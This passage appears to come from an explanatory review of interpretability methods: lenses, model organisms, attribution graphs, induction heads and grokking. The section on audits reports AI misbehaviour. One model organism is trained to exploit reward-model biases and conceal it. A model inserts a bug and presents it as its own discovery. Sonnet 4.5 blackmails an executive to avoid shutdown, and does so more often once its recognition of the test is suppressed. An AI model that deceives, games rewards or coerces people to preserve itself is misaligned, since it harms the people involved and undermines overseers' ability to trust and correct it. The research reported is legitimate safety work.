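Dehaene and colleagues also wanted evidence of *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. A later experiment mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the model's depth it jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and colleagues accept this as support. They had asked for evidence of competition too, but holding a concept in mind impaired the model's mental arithmetic only moderately.

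A more important objection for interpretability is that the J-space may be only the part of the workspace that single tokens can describe. Swaps often failed for concepts whose lens vectors were weak beforehand, such as small numbers. The model may handle these concepts outside the workspace, or inside it along directions that the lens misses. The same two explanations could account for the empty readouts in the first third of the network. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the results on an open-weight model, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic's models.

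### Models with planted behaviours

Readout methods need tests where the right answer is known. Researchers often use *model organisms*, which are models trained to behave in some odd or undesirable way. Gurnee and colleagues examined one trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. The two words never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and neither appeared with the logit lens.

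Such a success may depend on how the behaviour was planted. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models, each with about a billion parameters and based on OLMo 2 or Gemma 3, to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They tested activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering. For steering, they added the average difference between the trained and original models' activations and examined the resulting text. They left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because these gave too little valid signal.

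Most model organisms get their behaviour from extra training at the end, on example conversations or on synthetic documents that describe it. Szablewski and colleagues used both methods and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two responses. They used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, making six versions. For a seventh, more realistic version, they altered part of the data in OLMo's original DPO stage and ran that stage again, so the model learned the behaviour along with everything else in that stage.

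A behaviour is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so they adjusted the training until the versions showed it at similar rates. They excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because a language model could often guess the behaviour from their ordinary outputs. For the oracles and steering, a model guessed the behaviour without being told what to look for. For the lenses, they measured the probability of words related to the behaviour and estimated a noise floor by counting words related to the other behaviours.

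The results varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed between behaviours and between base models. The realistic version was nearly always the hardest or second hardest for oracles and steering, though the logit lens did comparatively well on it for Italian food. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with oracles on OLMo, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two and hardly changed in four. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models, the only ones on which this was tested.

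Distillation made the behaviours much harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models on the outputs of either the first set or models prompted to show the behaviour. Oracles averaged 41.1% accuracy on the first set, 16.3% on students of trained teachers, and 5.6% on students of DPO-trained teachers. One explanation they offer is that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves traces that a student doesn't pick up from its teacher's ordinary outputs.

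The models were small and the behaviours benign, so the accuracies may not carry over to large models. The study applied the lenses to average differences between two models, whereas Gurnee and colleagues read single activations of one model, so it doesn't directly test their use of the lens. It does weaken any claim that a tool works when the only evidence is that it exposed one planted behaviour. Most of the successes also required comparison with the original model, which an auditor of a real model often won't have.

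### Readouts in developers' audits

Anthropic's researchers have applied the Jacobian lens to material from the company's own audits. In one case, also discussed in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, the model received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It ignored them in its reply without saying why. The readout at the search results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. In the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" in the readout before the model wrote anything about deception.

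In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fictional" appeared early in the readout. Removing the lens vectors for about 28 such words reduced the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's good behaviour in the original test therefore depended partly on recognising it as a test, which an audit of the outputs alone could have missed.

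These are selected cases from a research paper. They show that a developer can use such readouts on audit material, but not that a release decision has depended on one. They also don't show how often the readouts raise false alarms on innocent transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens alongside other auditing tools. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does, and not appear in the readout.

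## How features combine in circuits

A readout can show that "spider" is present halfway through a model and "8" near the end, but not which parts of the model turn "spider" into "8". To find out, researchers propose a circuit, which is a set of parts and the connections between them, and test it by ablation. The parts are *sufficient* if the behaviour remains when everything else is ablated, and *necessary* if ablating them disrupts the behaviour.

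The whole model passes both tests, so a useful circuit must also be small. Redundancy complicates the test of necessity. In the earlier example of a hidden unit with a spare copy, the pair is necessary even though neither unit is necessary on its own.

### Two early circuits

Barez and colleagues trace the idea to the "Circuits" programme of 2020, in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied image classifiers. A well-known example is a group of neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that detect curves, each at its own orientation. Neurons in earlier layers that detect lines and simpler curves excite a curve detector where their orientation fits the curve and inhibit it otherwise. The researchers later used this account to set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, and these detectors responded to curves much as the trained neurons did.

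In 2022, Wang and colleagues did something similar for the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. They therefore counted a head as part of the circuit if ablating it had an effect once some other heads had already been ablated.

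Patching every part separately takes one run of the model per part. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, as

(a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M,

where a_clean and a_corrupt are a part's activations on a normal and an altered input, and ∇M is the gradient of the measured output M on the altered one. Like any gradient, it can miss the effect of a larger change. If M = ReLU(a) and patching changes a from −1 to 2, M rises by 2, but the estimate is zero. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the estimates with real patching in two models that control robots. They agreed closely in one, GR00T N1.7, but not in the other, π0.5.

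### Transcoders

Attention heads and neurons often have several unrelated functions, so researchers later began building circuits from sparse features. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are awkward for this because MLPs are nonlinear. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on an MLP's input and another on its output, the effect of an input feature on an output feature depends on what else is active.

A *transcoder* replaces the MLP instead. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to reproduce the MLP's output:

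z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), MLP(x) ≈ Dz + b.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later one. If aᵏ holds the feature values at layer k, the reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

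ŷˡ = D¹ˡa¹ + D²ˡa² + … + Dˡˡaˡ,

where Dᵏˡ is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ (written l in the superscripts).

Cross-layer features make circuits shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced all seven with features in layer 1.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives a *replacement model*. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test excluded easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that often chooses a different token can't explain the original's choice without some correction.

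### An attribution graph, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues make this correction separately for each prompt. The result is an *attribution graph*, a map of which features contributed to which others on the way to one output token:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream, and its MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's. These differences are the *error nodes*.
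3. Freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values. The features' activation thresholds are now the only nonlinearities left.
4. For each active source s and later feature or output t, compute the edge A = a_s · w, where a_s is the source's activation and w is the *virtual weight* between them. The virtual weight measures how strongly what s adds to the residual stream drives t, counting routes through the frozen attention heads but not through other features.
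5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

Suppose a feature has two sources, one with an activation of 2 and a virtual weight of 0.5, the other with an activation of 1 and a virtual weight of −0.3. The edges are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3, which sum to 0.7. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, the sum is above it and the feature's activation is 0.7. Without the stronger source, the sum would be −0.3 and the feature would be off, so removing an edge of 1 lowers the activation by only 0.7. If an error node contributed another 0.4, the sum would be 1.1, and the graph couldn't show where the 0.4 came from.

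Ameisen and colleagues decide what to remove by taking the absolute values of a node's incoming edges and scaling them to add up to one. In the example without the error node, the two sources get shares of 0.77 and 0.23. The researchers then sum over paths of every length to the output, much as VTRACE does for written reasoning. On one prompt, the graph kept 236 nodes after light pruning and accounted for 87% of the inputs to the important nodes. After the default pruning, it kept 55 nodes and accounted for 70%.

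People then inspect the features and combine related ones into *supernodes*. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts might all serve only to indicate that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic grouping that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a clustering method to reduce the manual work.

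### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or by using a similar sentence it had memorized.

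In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't pass through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it produce words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

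The change to Sacramento is the most convincing of these results, because it is a change in the original model's output and depends on the content of the intermediate step. Some of the effects on other features are less informative, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

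This example was selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia.

### Replacing the MLPs of an image encoder

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two sizes of CLIP's image encoder. The table shows classification accuracy for ViT-B/32, the version with larger patches, after they replaced some or all of its MLP outputs.

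| Dataset | Original | Class token, all 12 layers | All tokens, last 5 layers | All tokens, all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 68.9% |

Replacing the MLP outputs for the class token alone is an easy test, because the original MLPs still process all 49 patches of a 224 × 224 image before attention passes their content to the class token. The test in the last column is closer to a full replacement model, and errors accumulate in it. Ordinary per-layer transcoders did slightly better in this test, with 53.9% on CIFAR-100 and 70.1% on ImageNet-100, so the cross-layer design did not improve accuracy here.

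Its advantage is that it splits each reconstructed output into contributions from earlier layers. If c is one layer's contribution and ŷ is the full reconstruction, the layer's score is c·ŷ/‖ŷ‖². For ŷ = (3, 4) with contributions (3, 0) and (0, 4), the scores are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. Features from the same layer contributed most to patches, while features from many layers contributed to the class token.

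To test the scores, Chatzoudis and colleagues changed the reconstruction of the last layer's MLP output. On ImageNet-100, removing the contribution with the highest score lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four preserved it. The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 60% whether they removed the top contribution or kept only the top four, compared with 61.3% for the full reconstruction. On COCO, neither change lowered performance by more than 0.3 points. They also didn't test removing a layer at random, which would show how much any layer matters. The result is not yet a circuit, because the scores cover whole layers rather than individual features and the method doesn't model attention.

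### Circuits in a vision-language model

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, adapted attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, an open vision-language model. Its image encoder turns each picture into 256 visual tokens for a 34-layer language model. Yang and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each of these layers on text, captioned images and questions about images, with at most 48 features active per token. The encoder has no transcoders, so the graphs start from its output.

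Features active on visual tokens are harder to label than features active on words. Yang and colleagues used attention rollout on the encoder to see which part of the picture a token represents, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region, so they also looked at small sets of related pictures. For example, looking at thirty pictures of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to identify. People then grouped the features and drew the circuits.

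Most features in the earlier layers responded either to visual content or to meaning expressed in words. Features that combined the two, such as one for both the look of Mars and the word "Mars", appeared from about layer 20. This fits the earlier finding that LLaVA's visual tokens become easier to read as words in later layers. But the boundary isn't sharp, because in one arithmetic example the visual tokens activated number features in lower layers. The estimate of layer 20 comes from inspecting selected circuits in a single model.

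#### Six fingers

Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5. It scored 6 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the visual tokens through features for the number five to the answer. They found no feature in the graph for six objects, though the model does have features for groups of three.

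The main text and the supplement explain the path differently. According to the main text, the encoder emphasises the general meaning of "hand", and the language model amplifies this until it outweighs any counting. According to the supplement, the answer comes from a visual feature for the appearance of a hand, and the model does not rely on the semantic concept. In both explanations, the model associates hands with five.

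It is also unclear whether the encoder fails to represent the sixth finger or the language model doesn't use that information. Yang and colleagues suspect the encoder because the graph has no feature for six. This is weak evidence, since the transcoder may never have learned such a feature or pruning may have removed it. Training a probe on the visual tokens to predict the number of fingers would be a more direct test.

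#### Sums in pictures

When the model was given a picture of a simple sum such as 1 + 2, visual features for the numeral 3 became active in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues conclude in the main text that the model does part of the calculation with visual features. In the supplement, they suggest that a group of features for mathematical operations, in the upper middle layers, does the addition at the level of meaning. They acknowledge that they struggle to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from those that represent its result, and the visual features for 3 could be either.

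Sums written as text are easier to study, because researchers can test every combination of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues recorded features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On 36 + 59, one path computed the last digit while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the original tens digit. The pattern isn't fully reliable, since suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same pattern predicts 92. A similar set of pictures could show whether the visual features in Gemma depend on the numbers being added or on their sum.

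#### Testing the replacement

Yang and colleagues tested their circuits by changing features, as Lindsey and colleagues did. For an input with a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated features they had found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer then changed to Earth. However, they ran these experiments on the replacement model and judged the changes by inspection. The results show they understood part of the replacement model, but Gemma itself might respond differently to the same change.

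*DifFRACT* (2026) traces attribution graphs in image-generating models and checks them by removing one source at a time from the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. The median rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 for three models. These graphs rank influences fairly well, but many individual edges must be misleading.

### Grounding and hallucination

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained their own transcoders on the same Gemma model and compared them with sparse autoencoders. For each word in a caption, they scored every image patch by multiplying each feature's activation by the effect of its direction on the word's logit. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In their examples, the word's probability fell more when they chose the patches using transcoders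 than when they used sparse autoencoders.

It is unclear why the transcoders should do better. Both kinds of network approximate the same MLP output, and their reconstructions were almost equally good. If a patch's score is the sum over its features, both methods should give nearly the same total, apart from reconstruction errors and the constant terms. The examples therefore don't establish that transcoders describe the computation more faithfully.

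Damianos and colleagues also paired irrelevant pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches hardly changed the answer's probability, which shows that the model didn't need the picture, but removing any other patches would probably have had the same effect. The graphs for these questions had very few connections from the picture to the answer, which is more relevant to the method.

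Their final experiment used the shape of the graphs to detect hallucinations. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to questions about images, including 100 answers that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated, and summarised each graph with five numbers, such as the average length of its paths. A classifier trained on these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.68, where guessing should give 0.5. The most influential number was the average distance between connected tokens, which was 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones. This distance may partly reflect the length of the question or answer. Damianos and colleagues compared the classifier only with guessing and with always predicting a hallucination, so a much simpler measure might work as well as the graphs.

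### From a graph to a mechanism

The error nodes guarantee that the corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, so this match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Even a transcoder that reproduces an MLP's output without error can compute it differently. For example, the network we saw earlier computes |x₁ − x₂| + (x₁ − x₂). A transcoder with the single feature ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a decoder weight of 2 matches it on every input, but the graph would show one part where the network has two.

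Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore less reliable for a long chain than for a single step. The shorter paths of cross-layer transcoders don't necessarily solve this. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph didn't include this interaction. If the features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is simpler but less accurate.

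#### Computation missing from the graph

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing backwards stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request written with scrambled capitals and letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

Freezing attention also leaves out what determines where attention heads attend. Suppose the model has to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows that information from option B reached the answer, but not why the heads attended to B, which is the main thing to explain for this prompt. The same explanation is missing for induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention frozen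 in their interventions, so those tests can't reveal the missing part.

Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when a question is about a familiar person. Explaining why the model answers requires explaining why these features are inactive, but the graph includes only active features by default. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, such as "Michael Batkin" instead of Michael Jordan, can reveal which features are missing.

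#### Other prompts and other routes

Each graph describes one prompt, and the model may use different features for the same task on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand can hide this variation, because boxes labelled "say 'during'" in two circuits may contain different features.

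A model can also use several routes to the same answer on one prompt, as in the Dallas example. If the shortcut alone were strong enough, blocking the route through Texas would not change the answer, as with the spare copy. Substituting California for Texas helps because the two routes then favour different answers. The relative strength of the routes could still differ for another city.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold across prompts by examining the virtual weights without multiplying them by activations. Many large weights linked features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Giving more weight to pairs that are often active together made the connections easier to interpret, but it also hides inhibition, because a feature that always keeps another off is never active alongside it.

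## Sudden changes during training

The circuits in the previous section were found in finished models. Ablating part of a finished model can show that the output depends on that part, but not that the model needed to develop it to learn the behaviour. Naomi Saphra argues in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that some structures may be vestigial, forming early in training and later losing their use. For example, image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, even though the neurons look essential. Removing a vestigial structure after training can still hurt performance because the rest of the network has adapted to it.

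### Two meanings of developmental interpretability

In its broad sense, *developmental interpretability* is any study of how a model's internal structure changes across training checkpoints. Kendiukhov (2025) uses the term this way in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, applying it to research on how mechanisms form, evolve and stabilise.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in its narrower sense, for a programme that models training as Bayesian learning. An idealised Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrives. The researchers use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to make predictions about this learner, and they apply the theory's measuring tools to real training runs. Hoogland has since said that he reserves the term for this method. He calls the broad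 field "interpretability-over-time", and points out that it is older than his programme and doesn't need the theory. He acknowledges that many people use the two names interchangeably.

The best-known studies of sudden changes belong to the broad field, although one of them, on induction heads, helped to inspire the narrower programme.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

In the text "A B C A", an *induction head* raises the logit of B as the next token. It usually depends on another head in an earlier layer:

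1. The earlier head, a *previous-token head*, copies information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at B now also encodes "preceded by A".
2. At the final A, the induction head's query matches the keys of positions preceded by A. Only B's position fits.
3. The induction head copies B from that position and raises its logit.

If B's position scores 4 and the other three score 0, softmax gives B a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 3) ≈ 0.95. The procedure works for any A and B, even if the pair never appeared in the training data.

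Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in large models. They define in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measure it as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th.

They followed 34 models through training. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. During the same period, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a small bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, which have no earlier head to pass on the preceding token.

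The change was also visible in predictions of individual words. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursley" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Whether induction heads cause in-context learning

Another possible explanation for the shared timing is that models first learn to combine layers at this point, which would let many mechanisms form at once. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 checkpoints for the larger models, so the timing for those models was imprecise.

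They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key at B can now include A without help from an earlier head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, though the change gives every head access to the preceding token and might help other mechanisms too.

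Ablations gave the strongest evidence, showing that nearly all in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and describe their case for those models as correlational.

Later ablations partly fill this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from language models that had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

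*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from small open models. This clearly impaired copying in some of them but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. The weak results are hard to interpret because other induction heads may do the same job. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more, which suggests that induction heads aren't the whole mechanism.

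In a modern counterpart to the smeared-key experiment, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) built a copying head into models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied better than ordinary ones but had only 4 induction heads on sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Induction heads apparently form because copying is useful, and fewer form when the model already has another way to copy.

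### Grokking

A network can fit its training data long before it generalises to new data, a delay called *grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

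#### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers by turning them into angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°. This is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k, and combines two numbers using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

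The output matrix then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

A single value of k separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The scores are so close because 8 × 14 = 112 is nearly a full turn of 113. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

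Ablations support this account. Removing the directions for these five frequencies from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing all the other frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%.

#### Measuring the circuit before it is visible

A *progress measure* is a number that changes gradually as a mechanism forms. Nanda and colleagues derived two from the finished algorithm and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits. The *excluded loss* is the training loss when those frequencies are removed.

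| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During the second phase, the network relies more and more on the five frequencies even for examples it has memorised, so removing those frequencies does increasing damage. Test loss drops only later, when the memorised solution disappears.

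Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues later tested this kind of explanation, as Barez and colleagues describe. If weight decay determines which of the two solutions a network learns, a network that has already generalised should return to memorising when training continues on a much smaller dataset, and it did.

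Nanda and colleagues had to work out the trained network's algorithm before they could construct their measures, and the measures couldn't predict when test loss would drop. The measures also may not transfer to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies dominate works well for modular addition, but that a better measure for multiplication is how strongly the weights favour either sines or cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings can produce different circuits even for addition.

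### Preventing a structure from forming

Researchers can test whether a model needs a structure in order to learn by trying to stop the structure from developing. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) did this with BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object.

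In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. As the fall began, the heads' attention suddenly started to follow grammatical relations. Soon afterwards, accuracy rose on BLiMP, which tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the attention weights between grammatically connected words, using the strongest head for each pair. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

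| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training also prevented the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy. This is good evidence that the structure normally contributes to learning grammar. Chen and colleagues call it necessary for handling complex grammar, but that is too strong, because the model trained without it still scored 0.67, and guessing would score 0.5. They concede that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities. Promoting the structure didn't improve grammar, and across ordinary runs the amount of structure didn't correlate with the model's capabilities.

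The small benefit of brief suppression faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which brief suppression gives a head start. In the fully suppressed models, the loss fell noticeably at around step 6,000, apparently because the models learned this other strategy. Ending the suppression during that drop produced the worst models.

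A penalty on attention can also fail to prevent the behaviour it targets. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, but the models still learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. Such experiments test one attention pattern, and the same information may reach the output by another route.

### What counts as a phase transition

Chen and colleagues use "phase transition" interchangeably with "breakthrough", "break" and "emergence". They locate a break at the checkpoint t that maximises

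[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is a measure such as accuracy and Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose accuracy at five successive checkpoints is 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.62 and 0.70. The break is at the third, where the gain per checkpoint rises from 0.01 to 0.10. But the expression has a maximum on smooth curves too, so it can locate a break without showing that the change was sudden.

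Physicists use the term "phase transition" more strictly. They mean that a large system settles into a different state when a condition such as temperature crosses a critical value, and properties such as density change abruptly. The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In Bayesian learning, the counterpart is a shift of probability from one region of possible weights to another once the amount of data passes a critical value. A free-energy formula can describe this shift.

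An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, doesn't require anything like this. Suppose a network's output is u = ab, the product of two weights, and the correct output is 1. The weights start out equal, and training reduces the loss ½(1 − ab)² in very small steps. The output then follows

du/dt = 2u(1 − u),

which produces an S-curve. If both weights start at 0.01, the output takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 but only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The start is slow because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. The same smooth equation applies throughout.

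Induction heads may develop in a similar way, because the two heads are of little use without each other. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers had to pick the right label from examples in their context, and their loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed. But as Barez and colleagues point out, many of the heads developed gradually, and the sharp drop came from their combined effect. Olsson and colleagues call the change in their models a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. Their curves show a rapid change but don't establish a phase transition in either of the strict senses.

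### Jumps that a metric creates or hides

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. They were comparing models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, which looks like a sudden new ability.

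This explains only some of the reported jumps. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference between losses, which involves no threshold, and Chen and colleagues found that their breaks persisted with continuous metrics. The test loss also drops sharply in grokking, but the progress measures show that the circuit had been forming for thousands of epochs, so a genuine jump in behaviour can have gradual causes.

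Averages can hide sudden changes. If a model learns a thousand skills, each abruptly but at a different time, its average loss can fall almost smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe two attempts to find these hidden changes. Chang and colleagues followed the loss on a million individual tokens through five training runs. Some tokens showed sudden changes at consistent points in different runs. The consistency matters because a search through a million noisy curves would find some jumps by chance. A 2026 method called POLCA groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways. It found concepts that models learned abruptly without any visible effect on the overall loss curve.

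### How far the patterns hold in larger models

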